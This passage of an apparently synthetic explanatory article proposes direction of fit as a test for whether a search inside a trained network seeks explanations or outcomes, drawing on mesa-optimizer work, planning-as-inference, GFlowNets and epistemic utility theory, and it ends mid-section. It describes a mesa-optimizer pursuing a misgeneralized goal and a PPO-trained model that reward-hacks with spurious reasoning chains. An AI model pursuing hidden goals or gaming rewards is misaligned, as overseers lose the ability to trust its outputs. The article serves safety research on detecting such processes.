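# Direction of fit as a test for whether an internal search seeks explanations or outcomes

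## Internal search and direction of fit

Direction of fit is a philosophical term for the difference between states that ought to match the world, such as beliefs, and states that the world ought to match, such as desires. Someone whose belief doesn't match the facts should correct the belief, while someone whose desire doesn't match them will try to change the facts. A trained artificial neural network may contain a search that generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best. Some searches look for the explanation of a set of facts, and others look for the output that would bring about a certain result. Direction of fit could be used to distinguish them by checking whether the score measures how well a candidate fits the evidence or what the network's output would do in the world.

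Interest in such a test comes from AI safety. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces a neural network's algorithm by adjusting the network's numerical parameters until its outputs do well on some task. Developers learn only afterwards, if at all, how the trained network does the task. If it does so by steering towards some result in the world, they have reason to want to know, because the result may not be one they would choose. No single published work seems to state the test in full. Its parts come from the philosophy of mind, causal modelling and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

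### Candidates, score and selection

An internal search is a process inside a network that generates candidates, ranks them by a score, and passes on the best, or a sample of the better ones. Much of this vocabulary comes from work on learned optimizers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents.

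On this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search, although the person who designed it did. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as one alternative. On that view, roughly, a system has goals if treating it as having them is a good way to predict it.

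Training selects among networks using the developers' objective, but if a trained network runs a search of its own, it selects among its candidates using a second objective, which nobody wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. In their maze example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" score equally well, so training cannot distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the agent may then navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door. They cite experiments in which recurrent networks had learned optimization algorithms as a reason to think that training could produce a mesa-optimizer.

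Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. A small engineering problem shows why one might doubt that it is sufficient.

Suppose a water pump has stalled, and a log holds the pressure, motor current and flow up to the moment it stopped. One program infers whether the fault is a blocked filter, a seized bearing or a broken gauge. It scores each fault by how common it is in pumps of this type and how well it would explain the readings in the log, then prints the highest-scoring one. Another program chooses which of three valves to open. It estimates how much water would be flowing ten minutes after opening each valve, then sends the command to open the one with the highest expected flow.

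The fault-finder runs an explanation search, scoring hypotheses by their prior plausibility and their fit to fixed evidence. The valve-chooser runs an outcome search. Its candidates are outputs or plans, which it scores by their expected effects. Both programs generate, score and select candidates, and both represent the score explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues' definition would cover both, since it includes learning algorithms, which search for parameters, and planners, which search for plans.

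This is a problem for anyone building an agency detector, a method meant to find goal-directed processing inside a network. A detector that looks only for the loop of candidates, scores and selection will flag the fault-finder as readily as the valve-chooser. False alarms could be very common, because a network that settles on one reading of an ambiguous sentence, or recognises a bird in a blurred photograph, may well do it by weighing several interpretations against each other. People who get an alarm for every such case will learn to ignore them all, including those set off by a planner. Hubinger and colleagues' definition is also broader than their particular worry, which was optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world. Detecting search alone does not show whether an optimizer's objectives and procedures generalize in this way.

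### The shopping list and the detective's record

The usual introduction to direction of fit is a story from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record might end up containing the same words, so the difference between them cannot lie in the words.

The list and the detective's record differ in how a mistake is corrected. Suppose the list has "butter" on it and the man has bought margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective's record has "butter" on it, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word is the right correction. Philosophers commonly extend this distinction to states of mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional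 Attitudes* assigns a mind-to-world direction of fit to believing, suspecting and expecting, and a world-to-mind direction of fit to desiring, wishing and hoping.

The two pump programs differ in the same way. If the fault-finder prints "blocked filter" and the filter turns out to be clean, the diagnosis is wrong and needs to change. It would make no sense to block the filter to make the diagnosis correct. If the valve-chooser opens a valve and the pipe stays dry, the flow needs to change, because lowering the target to zero would not fix the problem.

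The valve-chooser's forecast of how much water each valve would let through is like a belief, because if it is wrong, the forecast should be corrected. The standard by which the program ranks the valves, that more water is better, has the direction of fit of a desire. Since one system can contain both, we should ask about the direction of fit of a particular part rather than of the whole system, and in a search the relevant part is the score.

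### Three readings of the metaphor

"Fit" is a metaphor, and philosophers have spelled it out in at least three ways that matter for networks.

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), explains direction of fit as a difference in the causal dispositions of beliefs and desires. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to persist and disposes the person to bring p about.

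In *Direction of fit* (1992), Lloyd Humberstone distinguishes beliefs from desires by what a person intends to do if the world doesn't match them. Someone who believes that p intends not to believe it if p is false, while someone who desires that p intends that p be the case, given that they desire it.

The third reading is evaluative, and it is the one that Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, find in Anscombe. On their view the metaphor is about what makes actions and beliefs good. An action is valuable, relative to a desire, to the extent that it causes the world to satisfy that desire. A belief is valuable to the extent that it is accurate, and it earns nothing for having made itself accurate. Their example is extreme. God believes that there is light when there is none, and the belief causes there to be light. The belief has no epistemic value while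 it is false and does have value once it is true, but at no point does it have value *because* it brought the light about. (They accordingly judge a state of belief and the act of adopting it by different standards.)

Konek and Levinstein think this reading is the best explanation of the metaphor, but they decline to use it as an account of what beliefs and desires are. Archer notes in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit* that it is still debated whether Anscombe held a theory of direction of fit at all.

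Of the three accounts, Smith's looks the most useful to an engineer, since one can give a system contrary evidence and observe how it responds. It also faces the best-known objection. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give several counterexamples. Fred is sure that it will not rain, and he stays sure even when enormous black clouds approach and he agrees that it looks like rain. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could change his mind. If beliefs are states that give way to contrary perceptions, then Fred and Jim do not have these beliefs, which is hard to accept. The test also misclassifies desires. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but her allegiance disappears as soon as they start losing. By Smith's test, she believed that they would win but never wanted them to.

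One defence is that Smith describes only what a belief *tends* to do. A fragile glass may never break, and Fred's belief may likewise have a tendency to give way that something else overrides. Sobel and Copp reply with the example of apparent puddles on a hot, dry road. They claim that an experienced driver who sees them has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. One could avoid this counterexample by restricting the account to perceptions that the person accepts as evidence. But accepting something as evidence against p already means having a belief about it, so the account would assume the notion of belief it was meant to explain.

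The better reply is that beliefs ought to yield to evidence, whether or not they always do. Helton clearly separates these two claims in *The Revisability View of Belief*. On this reply, Fred does believe that it will not rain, but his belief violates the norm. Gregory (2012) defends a normative account of this general kind in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, and *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) calls Sobel and Copp's pessimistic verdict premature for the same reason. Sobel and Copp anticipated this reply. They argue that if beliefs ought to track the world and desires need not, some underlying difference between the two must explain why different norms apply, and a theory should describe that difference. They leave open whether a richer account, based on many differences in how beliefs and desires function, could succeed.

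Sobel and Copp's complaint seems fair when applied to theories of the human mind, but it does less damage to a test for internal searches, which does not have to say what belief is. In the pump program, we can identify the log as the evidence without first settling what a perception is. The underlying difference that Sobel and Copp ask for can also be found in what the score computes. Their examples still show why the test should not rely on stubbornness. A fault-finder that gives "blocked filter" such a high prior plausibility that no possible reading could dislodge it behaves like Fred. A valve-chooser that drops its target whenever the target proves hard to reach behaves like Sue. A test based on stubbornness would wrongly classify the first as goal-directed and the second as not.

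### Parts of a network that have no intentions

All three readings were originally about people, and a search inside a network is at most a part of something like a person. Humberstone's account does not apply to such a search, because it requires second-order intentions about one's own states, which a sorting routine does not have. Using the developers' intentions instead would not help, because people look inside a trained network to find processes that the developers did not intend.

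Smith's account also applies to internal search, because a component can persist or give way when its inputs change even if the system has no intentions. But the account still misclassifies some cases, so it should be treated as evidence about direction of fit rather than as the definition.

The evaluative reading applies to searches with a slight change. Konek and Levinstein ask what makes a belief or an action good. For a search, one can instead ask what makes a candidate *score* well, which is a factual question about a computation. "Blocked filter" scores well because it is a common fault and would explain the readings, while "open the second valve" scores well because water would probably flow. Neither answer refers to an intention or depends on how well the search performs.

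The question is about the score, not about each candidate. While the fault-finder is considering "seized bearing", that candidate is not yet a belief, so the fault-finder has made no mistake if the bearing is fine. Archer makes a closely related point. He argues that assuming and fantasizing share belief's direction of fit, although nobody has to give up an assumption or a fantasy because it is false. He proposes identifying direction of fit by the inferences a state can enter into instead. From "the office door is shut" and "if the door is shut, the professor is away", it follows that the professor is away. That conclusion does not follow if the first statement is replaced by the command "shut the office door!" In a network, one might look for the same contrast in whether later processing uses a state as a premise or an instruction.

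Finding a representation does not by itself show its direction of fit. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews attempts to locate beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. One proposal it discusses lists a "directive function" among the marks of an intention, meaning that the state has the function of bringing the world into line with its content. A component could in principle meet this criterion, because it requires no further intention behind the state. But Friedman and Duede doubt that the standard tool, a probe, can establish this much. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's internal activity. They point out that a probe that separates true statements from false ones may be unable to distinguish belief from mere acceptance, which means treating a claim as good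 enough to act on. In the pump example, a probe that finds "water is flowing" inside the controller could have found a reading, a forecast or a target.

Some states can't be sorted by direction of fit because they have both directions. Many theorists distinguish indicative content, which informs whatever receives it, from imperative content, which gets the receiver to make something happen. The philosopher Ruth Millikan drew attention to representations that have both kinds of content, usually called pushmi-pullyu representations (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). An engineering example would be a low-pressure signal that reports the pressure and also trips a relief valve. Ward (2026) would be more reluctant to say that such a signal has directive content. On his account, a state that shapes what a system does is a representation only if it brings about an outcome in a way that can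 be decoupled from the system's behaviour. A wire that can only trip one valve probably fails that condition, while a target flow that a program could reach through any of three valves is more likely to meet it.

A score can also mix the two directions of fit. A program might rank diagnoses by their fit to the log and add a bonus for any diagnosis that would get the repair crew to restart the pump sooner. Its output would still look like an explanation, and most of the score might come from fit to the log. But the bonus rewards a diagnosis for what people will do after reading it, and to that extent the program is running an outcome search.

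### The naive criterion

Under the simplest version of the test, a search is benign if its objective refers to the model's own beliefs. "Beliefs" here means whatever the network stores and uses as information, such as readings, hypotheses and the probabilities it attaches to them. The fault-finder passes because its score draws only on what is already in memory, and a hypothesis wins by agreeing with that information. The valve-chooser fails because its objective is about water in a pipe. The test is appealing because an inspector who could locate the score inside a network would only need to determine what it refers to.

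The closest published statement is probably *thoughts on dangerous learned optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong that distinguishes optimizing for a goal from running a search as one step in a task. A system trying to "acquire the biggest rock" has to act in the world to get rocks, whereas one trying to "find the biggest rock in this list of sizes" does not. The author says they are confused and is unsure whether the distinction is real, but sees no strong argument that the second kind of search is dangerous. They expect supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, to produce this second kind. They expect goals to come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions.

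A commenter pressed the author on whether a supposedly harmless search would stay harmless if it were strong enough to solve hard problems. The author replied that a jump from answering questions well to changing the state of the world would be very strange, but allowed one exception. A language model trained with reward over a whole conversation might make the jump, because its outputs affect its later inputs. The naive criterion doesn't cover this exception because it is based only on what the objective refers to, not on what the outputs do, so it depends entirely on the meaning of "refers to".

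In this criterion and every refinement of it, calling a search "benign" means only that it does not select for effects on the world. A benign search may still be inaccurate. The fault-finder that blames the filter whatever the log contains is benign, but a crew that trusts it will clean the filter while a bearing burns out. A benign search may also be unsafe to use, since an accurate account of why a pump failed can show someone how to make the next one fail. And a search that is not benign may be just what its owners want, as when a waterworks buys a valve-chooser to make water flow.

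## One algorithm for both kinds of search

An inspector who finds a loop of candidates, scores and selection inside a network often can't tell from the details of the algorithm whether it is searching for an explanation or an outcome. A standard method for finding the likely causes of an observation also finds the actions likely to achieve a goal, and researchers have used it for both since at least the 1990s. The pump example is simple enough to show this with numbers.

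### Finding the fault

Suppose blocked filters cause 60% of stalls in pumps of this type, seized bearings cause 30%, and broken gauges, which make the controller shut down a healthy pump, cause 10%. These are the priors, the probabilities of each fault before anyone looks at the pump's log. The log of the latest stall shows the pressure reading dropping to zero within a second. A blocked filter produces such a log 10% of the time, a seized bearing 50%, and a broken gauge 90%. These are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence given each fault.

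Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the probability of each fault once the log has been taken into account:

P(fault | log) = P(fault) × P(log | fault) / P(log)

| Fault | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked filter | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Seized bearing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Broken gauge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.30, which is P(log), and dividing each product by 0.30 gives the posterior. The seized bearing has the highest posterior probability, although it is neither the most common fault nor the one that best predicts the log.

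With three faults, a program can do this sum. With millions of combinations of faults it can't, because P(log) requires adding up a product for every combination. A sampler avoids the sum. The simplest kind, a rejection sampler, draws a fault at random according to the priors and keeps it with a probability equal to its likelihood. In 1,000 draws, it gets about 600 blocked filters, 300 seized bearings and 100 broken gauges, and keeps about 60, 150 and 90 of them respectively. Of the roughly 300 it keeps, 20% are blocked filters, 50% seized bearings and 30% broken gauges, which is the posterior.

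This sampler throws away 700 of its 1,000 draws, and would throw away nearly all of them if good explanations were rare. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods are less wasteful. One common version starts at one fault and repeatedly picks another at random as a possible switch. It always switches if the new fault has a larger product. Otherwise, it switches with a probability equal to the new fault's product divided by the current one's, so it accepts a switch from "seized bearing" to "broken gauge" with probability 0.09/0.15, or 0.6. In the long run, it spends half its time on the bearing, 30% on the gauge and 20% on the filter.

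Both samplers run explanation searches, and the log stays fixed throughout.

### Putting a goal where the evidence was

Replacing the log with a goal turns this method into a planner. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard derivation. The candidates are now trajectories, which are sequences of actions and the states of the world that follow them. A reward function scores how desirable each step is.

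Levine adds a variable O to each step, which is either true or false and can be read as "success". He sets the probability that O is true to exp(reward), the number e raised to the power of the reward. A probability can't be greater than 1, so no reward may be above zero, but subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them achieves this without changing the problem. Because the probabilities for the separate steps multiply, the probability of success at every step is exp(total reward). This takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule:

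p(trajectory | O) ∝ p(trajectory) × exp(total reward)

∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, p(trajectory), covers how likely the actions are before anyone considers the goal (Levine treats all actions as equally likely) and how likely the world is to respond as the trajectory describes. The planner then sets O to true, as though it had observed success, and infers which actions came before that success.

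Suppose that opening the pump's first valve would earn a reward of 0, the second −1 and the third −2, and that the effect of each is certain. The rejection sampler draws the valves equally often and keeps them with probabilities of 1, 0.37 and 0.14. About 67% of the samples it keeps are the first valve, 24% are the second and 9% are the third. The code is the same as before, but here it infers which valve would explain a success that has not happened, so its output is a plan.

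Nobody observed the variable O. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) classes such variables among "fictitious observations" and proposes a version of planning as inference without them. O has the direction of fit of a desire, but Bayes' rule applies to it just as it does to the log, because the rule requires only a variable with a fixed value and a probability of that value under each candidate.

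Levine traces the idea through work by Todorov, Ziebart, Kappen and Toussaint, who gave it different names. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries credit Attias with introducing planning as inference in 2003 and apply it to active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as one process of inference.

Bayesian inference also describes a common way of training language models. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward, such as a prediction of which answers people will prefer, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal result is a posterior. The original model is the prior, and a text's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times exp(reward/β),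 where β sets the strength of the penalty. They call the reward "evidence". The word fits the mathematics, but this evidence is the assumption that the model does well by the reward, and the developers want to make that assumption true.

Korbak and colleagues also separate the choice of a target distribution from the choice of a method for approximating it. A developer can approximate the same posterior by training the model or by discarding unacceptable texts until a good one appears. An inspector who recognises the method therefore still doesn't know the target, and even knowing that the target is a posterior wouldn't show whether its "evidence" was a fact or a desired outcome.

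A recent system shows that an algorithm for estimation can be used for control with little change. Sequential Monte Carlo is a family of samplers for estimating something that changes over time from a series of observations. It could track the wear on a bearing by simulating many possible histories of the pump, weighting them by how well they predict each new reading, and replacing those that predict badly with copies of those that predict well. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri et al., 2026) uses it to steer language-model agents whose parameters can't be changed. The method runs several copies of an agent in parallel and weights each by the reward a separate network predicts it will earn. It then resamples, so that copies of the runs with high predicted reward tend to replace the runs with low predicted reward. In tests on simulated online shopping, science experiments and crafting in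 a Minecraft-like game, it beat methods based on prompting, and with enough computation it also beat a standard reinforcement-learning method. The search runs outside the language model, so it isn't an internal search.

### The optimistic planner

Replacing evidence with a goal causes a problem. Suppose an agent can choose a safe act with a reward of 1, or a gamble with a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 0.6, so the safe act is better.

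The rejection sampler, by contrast, keeps more gambles than safe acts. Subtracting the maximum reward of 3 from each payoff gives −2 for the safe act, 0 for a winning gamble and −3 for a losing one, so the sampler keeps them with probabilities of 0.135, 1 and 0.050. In 1,000 draws, it gets about 500 safe acts, 100 winning gambles and 400 losing ones, and keeps about 68, 100 and 20 of them. Gambles therefore make up 64% of the trajectories it keeps, and 83% of those gambles win.

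The arithmetic is correct. Suppose a colleague chose between the two acts by tossing a coin, and a lamp lit up with probability 0.135, 1 or 0.050, depending on what happened. If you see the lamp on, you should think it 64% likely that your colleague gambled and, if so, 83% likely that the gamble paid off. Seeing the lamp on is a reason to think your colleague was lucky. But a planner has only assumed that the lamp will be on, and this assumption gives it no reason to expect luck.

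Levine explains the defect as a false assumption of control. Setting O to true changes the probabilities of everything still uncertain, including how the world will respond to the planner's actions, so the planner acts as though it could influence chance as well as its own choices. In his equations, a risky act's value is the logarithm of the average of exp(payoff), which one very good outcome can dominate. This value is 1.57 for the gamble, although its average payoff is 0.6, and still 1 for the safe act.

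Levine repairs this by fixing the chances at their true values and letting only the choice of action vary. This is a form of variational inference, which looks for the closest match to a posterior within a restricted family of distributions. Here the family contains only distributions in which the gamble wins 20% of the time. The best member of the family balances high average reward against entropy, a measure of how evenly the choices are spread. It gives each act a weight of exp(average reward), which is 2.72 for the safe act and 1.82 for the gamble. The gamble's share falls to 1.82/4.54, or 40%.

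Exact inference takes the exponential of each possible payoff and then averages the results, while the repaired version averages the payoffs and then takes the exponential. Tolpin works through a similar choice between two acts that each pay either 1 or 0, and finds the same difference between the formulas.

The repaired planner still gambles 40% of the time, which is too often, because the method deliberately spreads its choices. This randomness fades as rewards grow, whereas the unrepaired planner's optimism gets worse. If every payoff were ten times as large, the repaired planner would gamble less than 2% of the time and the unrepaired one almost every time.

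The repair works because it separates beliefs from wishes. The 0.2 is a belief about the gamble, which only evidence about gambles should change. The wish for success should change only what the agent does. Exact inference lets the wish change both the action and the belief, so the agent expects to win because it wants to.

(Optimism is less of a problem when a search can run the world instead of imagining it. Hwang and colleagues can run many copies of a simulated shop and keep the run with the highest reward. If that run got lucky, the luck was real. A waterworks with one pump can't do this.)

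*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to think an inspector might be able to use the repair as a sign of planning. It presents several kinds of inference as versions of one optimization problem that differ only in how they weight the entropy terms. When actions have uncertain results, planning has its own set of weights and doesn't exactly match any of the usual kinds. An inspector who could recover these entropy weights from a network would have evidence about which kind of inference its search performs.

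But the sign would be unreliable. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues find that the usual kinds of inference are adequate for planning where there is little randomness, so a planner in a predictable setting may not show the difference. Training might also produce an unrepaired planner, which would be reckless but still a planner. Explanation searches can hold numbers fixed too. A fault-finder might reasonably use the manufacturer's failure rate for gauges and leave it unchanged after a single stall. To recognise a planner, the inspector would have to know that the fixed numbers represent chance events and the variable ones represent the system's own choices, and the form of the computation doesn't show what either represents.

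### Rewards that find explanations

The borrowing also goes the other way. Some researchers use policies and rewards, the standard equipment of goal-seeking systems, to sample hypotheses.

The main example is generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a kind of reinforcement learning for generating varied objects. A GFlowNet learns a policy that builds an object step by step. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push the policy towards the highest-reward object, but a GFlowNet learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. This is useful in drug discovery, where chemists want many different promising molecules because most candidates will fail.

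Now suppose the objects are diagnoses and the reward is prior times likelihood. The pump's three possible faults have rewards of 0.06 (blocked filter), 0.15 (seized bearing) and 0.09 (broken gauge). A policy might first decide whether the fault is in the machinery or the gauge. The two machinery faults have a combined reward of 0.21 out of a total of 0.30, so the trained policy chooses "machinery" 70% of the time. It then chooses between the filter and the bearing in the ratio 6 to 15. Overall, it produces "blocked filter" 20% of the time, "seized bearing" 50% and "broken gauge" 30%. These frequencies match the posterior that Bayes' rule gave, even though they come from a policy that learned from a reward.

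*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applied this to chains of reasoning. The paper treats a question X and its answer Y as given, and looks for the hidden chain of thought Z that connects them. The same setup covers missing sentences in stories. If a story starts with a hungry cat and ends with her full and sleepy, a good Z is that she ate a mouse. The reward for a chain is the probability the language model gives to the whole sequence of X, Z and Y. This is proportional to the posterior probability of Z given X and Y.

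In one experiment, they trained a six-billion-parameter model to add and subtract using a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time. The training problems had three or four numbers. On new problems with three numbers, the GFlowNet-trained model was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 72.1% for supervised training and 30.6% for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that maximizes reward. On problems with five numbers, the three models were right 40.7%, 12.8% and 5.6% of the time, respectively. The PPO model had found spurious chains of reasoning that earned high rewards, and it did not use the calculator correctly.

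These results are evidence that matching a reward can be safer than maximizing it when the reward is imperfect. They don't show a difference in direction of fit, because a search for an explanation can always return the single most probable fault, and a planner seeking an outcome can sample its actions in proportion to their expected benefit.

Hu and colleagues describe the answer, Y, in both ways. In one passage, Y is an "observation" from which the model infers the reasoning chain Z, while in another the chains lead to "the desired outcome Y". This is harmless for arithmetic, because the answer in the training data is both true and wanted. But if Y were "approve the loan", chosen because the bank wanted to lend, the same training would produce plausible reasoning for a conclusion picked in advance.

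Later work has brought the two fields closer. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) describes GFlowNets as a bridge between maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards varied behaviour, and amortized variational inference. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) uses PPO to train samplers, and lists Bayesian statistics and computational biology among the fields that need them. The uses of GFlowNets in *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) include designing molecules, which is a search for something to make, and reconstructing evolutionary trees, which is a search for what happened. *GFlowPO* (2026) uses a GFlowNet to find effective prompts for a language model, and cites others that look for prompts that make a model misbehave. The reward for those prompts depends on what they get the model to do.

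"Amortized" here means that the network does most of the computation for inference in advance, during training. A Markov chain sampler has to start again for each new log, whereas an amortized sampler learns to go more or less directly from a log to a plausible fault. This creates a further difficulty for an agency detector, because the candidates and scores may exist only during training. The finished network could then produce explanations or plans without any internal search.

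### Where the fixed value came from and where the answer goes

All these methods clamp a variable, meaning they fix its value and infer the others. The sampler's code doesn't record why the variable has that value. An example of one search used on two days shows what else an inspector would need to know.

On Monday the pump's log shows normal flow at noon, but the operator forgot to write down which valve she had opened. She was equally likely to have opened any of the three valves, and the probabilities of normal flow after opening each are 1, 0.37 and 0.14. A program clamps the outcome to "normal flow", infers that she opened the first valve with probability 67%, and writes this in the logbook. On Tuesday the pump has stalled. The program clamps the outcome to "normal flow" again, using the same three numbers as exponentials of reward. It gives the first valve a probability of 67% and sends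 the result to the motor that opens the valves.

Both runs use the same candidates, scores and selection, and the clamped variable has the same value. On Monday that value came from a flow sensor, and a different reading would have led to a different diagnosis. On Tuesday it came from a target. The sensor read zero, but the program kept "normal flow" clamped because the purpose of the search was to change that reading.

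Where the program's result goes matters independently of where its evidence comes from. Suppose the waterworks connects Monday's program to the valve motor, so that the controller repeats whatever the operator probably did. The evidence is still a real observation, and the program still scores valves by how well they explain it, but the result now opens a valve. If the engineers feed the program only logs from days when the pump ran well, they are selecting evidence according to the outcome they want, and the combined system will steer towards normal flow even though none of its variables is labelled "goal".

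In a trained network, an inspector has to trace the clamped variable's value back to its source and follow the output forward to what it affects, because variables are not labeled "observed" or "desired" and outputs are not labeled "logbook" or "motor". The test therefore has to be about causes and effects rather than the form of the algorithm.

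## Why an objective about the model's own beliefs is not enough

The naive criterion, that a search is benign if its objective refers to the model's own beliefs, is not enough. A system whose only objective is accurate beliefs can sometimes achieve it by changing the world to match them. A planner can also meet the criterion, because it compares options by their predicted results, which are beliefs. An inspector who relied on the criterion would ignore where a clamped value came from and where the output goes.

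The pump's fault-finder currently scores "blocked filter" by how well it fits a log that can no longer change. Suppose the engineers make a small change and instead score the program's diagnosis by its expected accuracy when someone opens the pump next week. The objective still refers only to the program's beliefs. But if the program also controls a valve that can wash silt into the filter, it can make a diagnosis of "blocked filter" accurate by blocking the filter, and a search over everything the program could do would find that option.

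### Emily and the summerhouse children

Philosophers have worked out a numerical version of this problem for people, using epistemic utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that this theory applies the methods of decision theory to states of belief instead of actions, and measures their purely epistemic value instead of their usefulness. On a popular version of the theory, that value is accuracy. A person's credence in a claim is her confidence in it, from 0 to 1. The Brier penalty is the squared difference between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For a credence of 0.8, the penalty is 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false.

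Normally, this penalty rewards honesty. If a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, a credence of 0.7 has the lowest expected penalty. But this depends on nobody's credence affecting the coin.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves devised a case, called Imps, in which opinions affect what happens, and Konek and Levinstein work through the arithmetic. Emily is in a garden, with a child playing in plain view in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − 0.5x chance of coming out to play. Emily knows all this.

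Suppose that her credence about each of the ten matches that child's actual chance of coming out. Her total expected penalty is then

(1 − x)² + 10 × (1 − x/2) × (x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

The first term is the penalty for the visible child, who is certainly there. The second is the expected penalty for the ten, because a credence that matches a chance of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p).

| Credence in the visible child | Penalty for that credence | Chance that each of the ten comes out | Expected penalty for the ten | Total |
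|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily's total is highest, and so worst, when she believes that the child she sees is there. It falls steadily as she becomes less confident, and it is lowest when she is certain that no child is there. That false belief adds a penalty of 1 but removes 2.5 from the total, because it makes the ten other children perfectly predictable.

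With fewer than four children in the summerhouse, Emily would do best to believe what she sees. With exactly four, every credence would have the same expected penalty of 1, and with more than four, she would do best to deny what she sees. Konek and Levinstein note that taking this "epistemic bribe" improves expected accuracy only on some measures, but that for any measure one can construct a case in which taking a bribe improves it.

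An objective like Emily's refers only to beliefs, so it satisfies the naive criterion. But her best option is best only because of its effect on ten other people.

### Certainty that makes itself true

Emily at least has to believe something false. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, describes a case, Handstand, in which even that is unnecessary. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that only self-doubt can stop you from doing a handstand, and that whatever credence n you have in success will be your chance of success. Your expected penalty is

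n × (1 − n)² + (1 − n) × n² = n(1 − n)

Konek and Levinstein derive this formula for a similar case from Greaves, in which a man is about to leap across a chasm. The expected inaccuracy is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5, 0.09 for a credence of 0.9, and zero for a credence of 0 or 1. Someone who cared only about accuracy would therefore try to become certain, and wouldn't mind whether she was certain of succeeding or of falling.

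Carr thinks it is reasonable to stay at 0.5. The teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure, so it gives no reason to favour either. You might also have good evidence, perhaps from your past behaviour, that you tend to stay undecided in such situations. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported complete confidence and complete disbelief but nothing in between.

In another version, based on an argument by Michael Caie, you will succeed if and only if your credence in success is no higher than 0.5. The most accurate option is a credence of 0.5 that you will succeed and 0 that you will fail. You will then succeed, and your total penalty will be 0.25. The rules of probability require the two credences to add up to 1, and the best you could do under that constraint is 0.5 for each, with a total penalty of 0.5. A believer who pursues accuracy can therefore do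 better by being incoherent.

Marxen argues in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future* that ordinary life is full of such cases. Sony, for example, is about to take a mathematics course that will go well if he does some unpleasant preparation and badly if he doesn't. When he is very confident that something will go badly, he can't make himself prepare for it. His history suggests a 50% chance that he will avoid this pessimism, so a credence of 0.5 that he will do badly seems right, and it carries a penalty of 0.25. But if he became certain of doing badly, he would almost certainly be correct, and his expected penalty would be close to zero.

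The reward also extends to related beliefs. If Sony is certain that he will do badly, he can be nearly certain that his average grade will suffer and that his parents will be frustrated, and these beliefs will probably be accurate too. In another of Marxen's examples, which involves no pessimism, someone who is certain that there will soon be a loud noise shouts across the room to warn his partner, and the shout makes his belief true.

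### Judging the belief or the act of adopting it

Konek and Levinstein reply with their distinction between a state of belief, which should fit the world, and the act of adopting it, which should have good effects. Where p is a set of credences, they assess the state and the act by their expected inaccuracy:

State: the sum over worlds w of c(w) × I(p, w)

Act: the sum over worlds w of c(w‖p) × I(p, w)

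I(p, w) is the inaccuracy of p in world w. The weight c(w) is the person's credence that w is the actual world, and c(w‖p) is her credence that w would be the actual world if she adopted p. Both formulas are about the accuracy of beliefs and use the same inaccuracy term. They differ only in whether the weights depend on p.

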